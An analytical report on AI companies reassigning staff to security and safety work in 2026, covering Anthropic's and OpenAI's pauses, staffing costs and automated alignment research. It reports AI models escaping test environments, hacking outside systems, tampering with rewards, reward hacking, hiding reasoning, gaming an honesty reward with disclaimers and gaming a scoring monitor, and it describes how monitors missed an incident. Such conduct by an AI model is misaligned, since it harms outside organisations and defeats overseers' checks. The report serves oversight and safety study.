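A company that halts work pays for it in salaries and late products, but much of the damage from a breach falls on its customers and on strangers. The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft exposed the email of 22 other organisations. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore stop work less often than the public would want, even if it estimates them correctly. The gap would probably be wider for an AI company, since outsiders would bear most of the harm if thieves misused its model or the model escaped its control.

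## What happened when AI companies moved staff to security and safety in 2026?

Anthropic moved technical staff to security and safety work at least twice in 2026, and published some figures each time. OpenAI paused several kinds of training and testing between July and September, but there is no public count of any staff it moved. Most of the pauses followed the news, from July onwards, that models under test at several AI companies had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic began its first staff move in April, before anyone had disclosed such an incident. It announced the second in November, along with a delay to its next model, and says no incident prompted the delay.

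| Measure | When | What stopped | Who moved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security effort | Early April to early summer | Most new product features, some research | About 150 product engineers, and researchers (no number given) | Most teams met their exit criteria |
| Anthropic's freeze on training environments | About a month from April | All changes to the environments in use | Nobody, as far as is known | A rebuilt system and fresh checks |
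| Anthropic's pauses after the July incidents | Up to several weeks | Some hacking tests, higher-risk training | No move announced | New monitoring, with some training still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI's pauses | July to September | Some training, testing and research use of models, then one release | No number given | In stages, as work met new security requirements |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | November to January at least | The first stage of training | Dozens, then more than 100 others | Anthropic will decide in January |

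### Anthropic's effort in April

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) is the main account of what the company did that spring. By early April, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model that well-resourced attackers would want to steal. The company's staff were running AI agents at a scale its usual controls could not handle, and it was adding infrastructure faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it. The security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and directed everyone towards the single goal of strengthening them, "superseding other work (including research) where necessary".

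Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also rotated into security and safeguards from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

Cloudflare's Code Red is the closest earlier case to Anthropic's, because it also moved people from outside the security team to harden internal systems. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. Engineers also retired old shared services and gave the company a live view of unexpected behaviour on its machines. But Anthropic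 acted on a forecast, not after an intrusion as Cloudflare did, so its response time can't be measured from an alarm.

Anthropic says its security team made the decision. At Microsoft, Zoom and Okta, the chairman or the chief executive gave the order. Anthropic's leaders presumably agreed, since a security team could hardly override research without senior support, but letting the security team decide may have made the order faster.

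Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer, after two or three months. Because teams could return at different times, a slow one did not hold up the others. Microsoft did something similar in 2002 when it had a named developer sign off on each Windows file. Anthropic has not published its criteria or said who judged whether teams had met them, so outsiders can't tell how strict they were. It also hasn't said what happened to the teams that took longer.

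### The reports that got the date wrong

Several news stories presented Anthropic's April effort as a response to the July incidents because Anthropic described it in a post about those incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company "is reallocating resources toward model security". ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* said the company "is seconding" 150 engineers. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* gave the number without a date. Fortune's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dated the move correctly.

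Anthropic had mostly finished its security push when it discovered that its models had been attacking strangers' computers. The wrong date changes what we can learn from the case, because it makes the push look like an emergency response in which a company moved 150 engineers within a month of a scandal.

### Two stoppages that were not staff moves

Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks in which its models practise. Its teams were building environments faster than the company could check them. Some had loopholes that let a model collect its reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview because of signs of reward hacking. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the models' written reasoning, which could teach a model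 to hide its actual reasoning.

For about a month, nobody could change the environments in use. One group rebuilt the system that runs them, while the people who had built each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, for faults ranging from loopholes to broken tasks, and put each one back into use only after repairing it. The pause resembles Microsoft's 2002 halt more than the security effort does, because people stopped adding things and searched their own work for flaws, without having to learn a new job first.

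Anthropic tested how much damage such flaws can do by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its test system, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the same model before that training nor several public Claude models behaved nearly as badly. Training concentrated on flawed environments can clearly do serious harm. But the experiment can't show how much the freeze prevented, because it did not include a model trained on Anthropic's ordinary mix of environments from before April. The freeze also left some flawed environments in use, because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

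Separately, after the July incidents, Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly suspended its own tests, and stopped training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, its engineers built a classifier, a program that detects a model's attempts to escape its test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August.

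The new monitoring has had mixed results so far. In a later post, Anthropic reported that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because they treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true.

### What the April effort missed

Anthropic's own answer is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, "and third-party evaluations above all". One outside firm had built all the tests behind the four incidents Anthropic found. The firm told the models they had no internet access but mistakenly left it open. Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic on its own clusters, but this did not affect tests in the firm's environments. Anthropic watched some risky evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

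One of the four break-ins happened in January. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, missed it. The company found it in August, while assembling records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. So when the 150 engineers began the security effort in April, the company's files already contained evidence of the January break-in, but the engineers were working on other dangers.

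Okta made a similar mistake in 2022, when it completed a security plan based on its previous break-in and then suffered a different one. Anthropic based its list on a forecast, which should cover more than a plan based on one past break-in, but the list still focused on the company's own systems. Outside contractors are easy to leave off such a list because no team inside the company owns their machines.

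The effort may still have served its purpose, which was mainly to protect the model weights and control the agents inside the company. Anthropic says that weaknesses in its own systems did not contribute to the July incidents. Outsiders can't check whether the effort succeeded, because there is no published measure like the security bulletin counts that followed Microsoft's halt.

### How large it was, and what it cost

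Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), and 150 engineers are 6.5 per cent of that. The workforce had more than doubled within months, so the share was probably lower by April. Adding the researchers would raise it by an unknown amount. The share of product engineers would be a better measure of the disruption and must have been much higher, but there is no published count of product engineers.

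If the 150 stayed for two to three months, they did between 25 and 38 person-years of work. That is 2 to 3 per cent of the labour that Gates's figures imply for the Windows halt. The comparison probably understates how much labour Anthropic moved, because AI now does much of the work. In informal polls and interviews in 2026, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but if the true figure is even a quarter of that, headcount is a weak measure of how much labour a company has moved. The company could strengthen its security team as much by giving it more agents and chips as by moving staff to it.

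Anthropic has not given a figure for how much the moves slowed its research, though it recorded one postponed project in May. The best indirect evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the Indian Express, METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic also finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

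The company moved 150 engineers and some researchers, paused part of its training in the summer, and still improved its models faster than in earlier years. Progress might have been even faster without the security effort. The estimate covers a whole year, which could hide a slow spring, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI, which was growing over the same months.

### OpenAI's pauses

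OpenAI stopped work in stages. In July it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. It then paused work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools that reached the internet. Later it set up a more restricted way to do this work and assessed each piece before letting it resume. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have hacking abilities that count as critical under OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, names the break-in and Astra as the two developments behind the company's new measures.

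Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of those measures. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. At the time, its largest planned run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs to check how the models behaved.

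The pauses continued into September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview reported in Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) that the company had slowed several runs and gone through a very painful reset of its processes. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt did not hold up new models for long, since thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* was already describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model around the start of December.

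The new security requirements isolate untrusted code more strongly, restrict network access and remove many standing privileges, with the strictest rules for Astra. Classifiers check the models' activity as it happens and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious breach and the responsible teams can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by an estimated 20 per cent.

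In these cases, the 30-minute rule comes closest to an error budget for AI safety, but it stops one activity at a time and does not move anyone to safety work.

### Did the idle staff change jobs?

Pausing a training run frees chips and some of its staff's time. Those staff could help the security team, but they could also continue capabilities work by cleaning data for the next run or studying the results of the last one. A pause is therefore weak evidence that a company moved staff to security or safety, unless the company says what they did in the meantime.

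There is little public evidence about OpenAI's response. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had "shifted resources towards safety", which could mean people, chips or money. Help Net Security says that the new requirements took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research. Engineers whose projects had stopped probably did some of that work, because they knew what each project needed to run. But OpenAI could also have relied on its existing security staff. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon.

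OpenAI put safety and alignment work first when it moved research to the secured environments. This also means that its pauses had interrupted some of the safety research. Alignment researchers run models with tools too, so a broad ban on tool use stops their experiments, and a company that wants more safety work from a pause has to restart those experiments quickly.

By contrast, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the newspaper is right, the team's members may have continued the same work in other groups.

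Anthropic's April freeze is the only one of these stoppages with a clear account of what the affected staff did. The company asked them to repair the environments they had built. Google and Meta disclosed their own break-ins in August and September, but neither appears to have announced a similar move of staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that companies had to use the extra time to build "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

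### Anthropic's second move, in November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger change. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the team that runs finished models. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now moving too.

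The November move is much closer than the April effort to what Cotra and others have proposed. Most of the people Anthropic counted in April were product engineers, who went to security, reliability and privacy. In November the staff came from the teams that make models more capable, and some of them went to alignment research. The numbers for the two moves can't simply be added, because Anthropic has not said when the "dozens" transferred, and they may include the researchers who moved in the spring.

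Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Setting a date for a decision avoids one weakness of the 90-day halts at Zoom and Okta. But Anthropic makes that decision itself, and the January date applies to the training run. No exit criteria or return date for the staff have appeared, so their transfer may turn out to be permanent.

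Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time and chips on later stages of training anyway. The dates in METR's assessment make this plausible, because Anthropic completed a training run in September or October and might have had a gap before the next. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers, which is a sacrifice whatever the training schedule.

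The staff moves seem better evidence of a change in priorities than the delay, but they are still imperfect evidence because safety work and capabilities work are hard to separate in the teams Anthropic drew from. Anthropic counts repairs to reinforcement learning environments among its alignment measures, so a researcher who used to build environments and now fixes them might be counted as a transfer to safety while doing nearly the same job. The fixed environments would probably also make the models more capable.

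Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise does not support the fear that investors will punish a company for slowing down.

Amodei also reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which he thought was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. It is unclear how many of these the April effort fixed. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to develop more powerful ones.

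### Who has checked any of this?

Almost everything known about Anthropic's staff moves comes from Anthropic. Anthropic and METR have signed an agreement for an independent review of the incidents. The agreement gives METR eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and access to employees, who may share confidential information. METR can also read records from outside the period of the incidents. It does not seem to have published any findings by the start of December.

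METR published two other pieces on Anthropic that autumn, but neither was an audit of the staff moves. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based solely on Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had far more access for its November assessment of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this protected information that could help its competitors.

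In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the commitment but argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept it, because both have intellectual property to protect. That concern hardly applies to staffing, because an evaluator with a list of who works on which team could count how many people moved and how many went back, then publish the totals without revealing anything about how the models work.

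## Which safety work could reassigned engineers do, and where does the comparison fail?

A company that moves 150 engineers to safety work gains little if they spend most of the surge learning how to do it. Software companies largely avoided this problem by asking engineers to repair systems they already ran. An AI company can do part of its safety work this way. The rest requires skills that most engineers don't have, and some of it involves problems with no known solution.

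### Work that a newcomer can start soon

No AI company appears to have published how long its transferred staff took to become useful, so the times in this table are rough guesses.

| Work | What a newcomer has to learn | Time before useful |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening systems (removing access, blocking traffic, replacing credentials) | Some security practice, since they often know the systems | Days |
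| Checking test and training environments | How models cheat, and how to seal an environment | Days for their own environments, weeks for other people's |
| Building monitors | What the company records about its models, and what looks suspicious | Weeks |
| Reading transcripts of what models did | How to judge doubtful cases | Days for obvious cases, months for hard ones |
| Alignment research on failures that tests can measure | Training methods, the tests and earlier research | Months, or less for people who already train models |
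| Alignment research on failures that nobody can yet measure | Nobody is sure | Unknown |

Most of the hardening in Anthropic's April effort was ordinary engineering. Someone has to find out which programs still need access to the model weights and cut off the others, and the people who wrote the programs can do this fastest. In 2002, Windows engineers were able to start a comparable search of their own work after half a day of training. But the on-call engineers at Amazon who got stuck on Log4Shell knew their services well and still lacked security knowledge, so newcomers also need someone with security expertise to ask.

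Engineers can check a test environment partly by following a list. After the break-ins of July 2026, Anthropic asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment's only outside connection was to the model. Testers should also have the model look for a way out under close supervision, and check that the task can be completed, because a model that can't succeed within the rules often looks for other ways. The prompt should tell the model not to access the internet, instead of saying it has no access, which was false in July. An engineer could do most of this in the first week.

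Reading transcripts is harder than it looks. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, though nobody had mentioned one. A careful newcomer might spot that. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty, and a newcomer could easily mistake those for honest caution. Anthropic's own reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments, so new reviewers would probably do better to start with clear cases and pass the rest on.

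Few product engineers could help to explain why a model misbehaved. To find out whether the models in the July incidents had realised that they were on the real internet, Anthropic's researchers reran them with small changes to the situation and inspected the models' internal states. Researchers who already train models have much more relevant experience. Reassigned staff may therefore take days or months to become useful, depending on their background.

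### Brooks's law and the tests of it

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he called this rule an "outrageous oversimplification". Newcomers produce little until they understand the project, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. A larger team also spends more time coordinating.

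Managers do notice the time that teaching takes. One of the 41 software professionals surveyed for *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* (2024) said that the team often had to assign members to support a newcomer, "and it incurs delays". In interviews for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019), software staff said that people with little or no work experience generally needed at least a month longer than others to settle in. Engineers who change teams within a company already know its tools and habits and many of their colleagues, so they should settle in faster than new hires.

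The best-known rebuttal of Brooks's law is *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999). McConnell had promoted the law himself before he stopped believing it. In Brooks's example, three people work for two months and then two more join, each needing a month of training. McConnell called this "absurdly conservative" because three people can't create a month's worth of things to learn in two months. He also argued that managers misjudge how late a project is. A team that expects to finish in three weeks refuses new staff because they couldn't learn in time, then finishes six months later and wishes it had accepted them. McConnell was arguing from experience and did not measure training time.

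Simulations suggest that Brooks's law holds only under certain conditions. Hsia, Hsu and Kung found that adding people to a late project always raised its cost, but delayed it only when enough of its tasks had to be done in sequence. In the model used in *Impact of personnel factors on the recovery of delayed software projects*, adding people with sufficient skill and experience shortened a late project considerably. These results depend on what the models assume about learning and teaching, so they mainly show which assumptions matter. Replacing thousands of credentials is easy to split among many people, since few replacements have to wait for others. Research is harder to split when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

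In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues studied 201 GitHub projects with more than 100,000 developers in total. They deliberately included many large teams, because nearly all projects are small. They measured output in several ways, such as lines of code changed, and adjusted for how developers worked on each other's code. Doubling a team's size was associated with 22 to 30 per cent less output per person.

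That is a large loss, but it is smaller than Brooks's law requires. If a team doubles in size and each person produces 78 per cent as much, the team still produces 1.56 times as much, or 1.4 times at 70 per cent. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which repeats the analysis on ten of the projects with several tools, treats a fall in output per person as support for the law, although the law concerns when the whole project finishes. The data also compare teams of different sizes and do not follow a late project while people join it, so they are better evidence of the lasting loss from coordination than of the loss from training.

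Gote and colleagues found that people produced less when more of their edits were to code someone else had written. That is a reason to assign engineers in a surge to safety problems in systems they built, as Anthropic did when it asked the owners of training environments to repair them.

### Thirty experts for 150 newcomers

A small model shows when a surge costs more expert time than it gains. The model and its inputs are invented for illustration and do not describe any company. Suppose that:

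- N people move to safety work for T weeks;
- each needs r weeks to become useful, and from then on works as well as an expert;
- until then, each takes up a fraction m of an expert's time.

Suppose N engineers are reassigned for T weeks, and each spends the first r weeks training, taking up m weeks of expert time per week of training. Each newcomer then does T − r weeks of useful work and takes up mr weeks of expert time, so the group's net gain in person-weeks is N(T − r) − mNr.

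For example, 150 people might work for ten weeks, roughly the scale of Anthropic's April effort. If each newcomer needs one day a week of an expert's time, m is 0.2.

| Weeks to become useful (r) | Work gained | Expert work lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 60 | 1,140 |
| 5 | 750 | 150 | 600 |
| 9 | 150 | 270 | −120 |

In every row, 30 experts teach full time until the newcomers are ready. A company with only ten experts can train 50 people at once, and its existing safety research stops during the training.

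The gain falls to zero when r equals T ÷ (1 + m), which is about 8.3 weeks here. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of people, so sending 300 people to work that takes nine weeks to learn just doubles the loss, to 240 person-weeks. If the original 150 instead stay for 26 weeks and still take nine to learn the work, the company gains 2,280 person-weeks. McConnell made a similar point about time, because he thought managers underestimate how much is left.

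The model overstates the surge's value in at least one way, by counting a newcomer's week as equal to an expert's. If an expert's week is worth three of a newcomer's, the break-even point drops to 6.25 weeks, and the loss at nine weeks grows to 660. The model also leaves out the time spent on coordination. In the surge's favor, people usually learn gradually, and some will do useful work before they are experts. Those who return to capabilities work may also take safety habits back with them.

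With these numbers, a ten-week surge suits hardening and environment checks but would probably hurt alignment research. A transfer of a year or more could suit both. Cotra's preference for raising the share of safety labour gradually, in advance, also fits these numbers, because staff would finish training before the crisis. Anthropic's November move fits them too, if the staff stay.

### Could AI agents do the work instead?

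Alignment research is a poor fit for a short surge because of the training it requires, but AI agents need very little of that training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far agents can get in reducing ten common failures in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (users tricking a model into helping with something harmful). Two of them worked at Anthropic, one through its fellows programme, and the third was at the University of California, Berkeley.

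Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way of training a small model to behave better, and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. A separate monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test questions as training data. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. Another program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's methods. They stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if they were no longer improving.

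A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, training that raised a model's result from 40 to 70 per cent closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method that didn't improve the result on every one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

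The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. The methods also improved the models' performance on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on larger models than the ones the agents had practised on.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people on seven of the ten failures. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its results. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. If all five agents ran for 6.4 hours, they cost about $130, excluding chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's idea.

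The comparison favours the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, while each person had a single attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, so the agents had almost nothing to beat. For deception, Anthropic's own summary says that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human ideas 20 per cent. It adds that the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues propose dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find. They do not treat the result as a direct contest.

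Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which they did not, and the two groups did about equally well. So for failures that tests already measure, a company would gain little by reassigning people to suggest training methods.

People would still have to watch for cheating. The monitors caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those, agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring. In the model above, the experts stop teaching when newcomers become useful, but people would have to check the agents' work for as long as it went on.

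Reassigned engineers would find it harder to help with research that nobody can score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could go badly wrong even if the agents mean well. Important parts of alignment research are hard to check, so agents might produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents would notice. The company would then believe that its next model was safe when it wasn't. More staff could help only if they were able to find the errors, which takes experience that newcomers lack.

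Agents may be changing security testing quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had attacked the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system was tested on eight questions against each of three generations of filter. It did better than the best outside attacker in 23 of the 24 cases and equally well in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders, who were working for rewards, had taken weeks to months. If this holds up, a company needs fewer people to look for weaknesses and more to repair them, which product engineers can do.

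In a surge, a company increasingly needs to move staff who build tests, run the AI agents' computing systems, check results and fix the problems the agents find. The agents also need chips. HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in September that the company had shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its computing from training new models to safety work. As agents take over more research, outsiders may learn more from a figure like that than from a headcount.

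### A known fix and an open problem

On the first day of Log4Shell, engineers knew that deleting one small file from each copy of Log4j would remove the danger. Nobody has a comparable fix for a model that deceives its developers. Anthropic, which employs many people to work on the problem, calls alignment "unsettled science". Adding engineers would have sped up the Log4j work, but it might not bring an alignment solution any closer.

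This objection is strong against a short surge into alignment research, but much weaker against surges in general. The Windows engineers in 2002 did not know which flaws they would find either, but they knew what a flaw looked like. Much of what went wrong at AI companies in 2026 was quite ordinary, such as an internet connection that a contractor had left open, which engineers in a surge could have closed.

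People disagree about how much ordinary care can reduce AI's risks. Amodei argues that the size of these risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. thezvi calls this an "operational excellence" theory, and grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence. If he is right, a successful surge could leave a company overconfident about its next model.

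### An alarm that people believe

Anyone could test a website for Heartbleed and get a clear answer, but evidence that a model is dangerous is easier to dispute. Anthropic's checks before release did not detect misalignment as severe as the July incidents revealed. A month after reporting those incidents, its researchers still could not say whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real. A manager who wants to halt a training run on evidence like this has to persuade people who can reasonably interpret it differently.

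Software alarms were often unclear too, at least at the time. Google took thirteen days to deal with its voice-assistant fault, and Microsoft spent ten days in 2023 on the wrong explanation for a break-in. Anthropic began its April effort without an alarm, because its security team expected trouble. A company can also settle some of the argument beforehand by deciding what evidence will count and what will happen when it appears, as an error budget does for reliability.

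Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does part of this for AI by naming abilities that would call for stronger protections. If a model could significantly help an expert team make chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than those behind past catastrophes, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, draft advice for policymakers, and protect more uses of the model at least as strictly as it protects its riskiest uses now. The roadmap also covers models that could do the work of large teams of top researchers, which Anthropic thinks are plausible as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its current safety goals by then.

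Neither trigger moves any staff. The published roadmap does not specify how many people would work on the new protections, which teams they would come from or who would decide. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its goals need company-wide efforts, and hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function" for cooperation between departments. Its switch of resources to security hardening in May 2026 was a one-off decision that followed no published rule. The full roadmap, which every full-time employee can read, might include more, because Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version.

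OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts is closer to an automatic trigger, but it stops the model and doesn't reassign staff. To cover staff as well, a framework would have to name the teams that would move, the work they would do and the date for reviewing the decision. The teams could then practise the move before they needed to make it.

### Stopping alone

Log4Shell interrupted nearly every large company at once, so a company that stopped work to deal with it lost little ground to rivals. An AI developer that finds a problem in its own model may have to stop while the others carry on. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed that July, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

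How much a company loses by stopping alone depends on the size of its lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei considers his company's six-week delay substantial, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Okta delayed its new products by 90 days in 2023, but its customers can't easily replace the software that controls every employee's login, while people can switch to another chatbot in an afternoon.

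The difference is smaller than it appears, because developers train their models in similar ways and probably share many of the same faults. Anthropic searched its own records in July because OpenAI had disclosed its break-in, and found that its models had done something similar. Google and Meta reported incidents within the next two months. If companies disclose such problems quickly, as software companies usually do with a flaw in a shared component, one developer's alarm can prompt the others to respond too. If a company keeps the problem secret, it halts work alone and its rivals remain exposed to the same fault.

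### What customers want

Zoom's users were angry about its privacy and Okta's customers feared another break-in, so they had reason to accept late features because the halt protected them. Customers of an AI company mostly want a better model, and much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on other people. New models bring in most of an AI company's revenue, according to Anthropic's IPO prospectus, as HeadTopics reports. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and has since settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

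Customers do care about some safety work, especially the security of their own data, and a company whose model attacks strangers may lose buyers who fear it could attack them. Employees can also apply pressure. In the essay that thezvi reviews, Amodei says Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have the same effect. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and thezvi suspects that some applicants name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Still, researchers are scarce, and a company that ignores what they want can lose them faster than it loses customers.

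### Knowing when it is over

A company can count its unpatched servers until none are left, but it can't count the ways a model might go wrong. A check that finds no problems is also hard to interpret. Anthropic tried a new check of whether a sample of its training data fitted its models' constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. The reviews may have been catching every problem, or both methods may have missed the same ones.

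The exit criteria can cover the assigned work instead of the whole problem. For example, each of Anthropic's repaired training environments had to pass a fresh review, so a team could tell when it had finished them all. For research on measurable failures, the company could follow the study by Chen and colleagues and have someone outside the team keep a test that the team never sees. The researchers could return to their usual work when their methods passed it. The tests the team does see would need to be varied, since agents that practised on a single test found methods that did not carry over to others.
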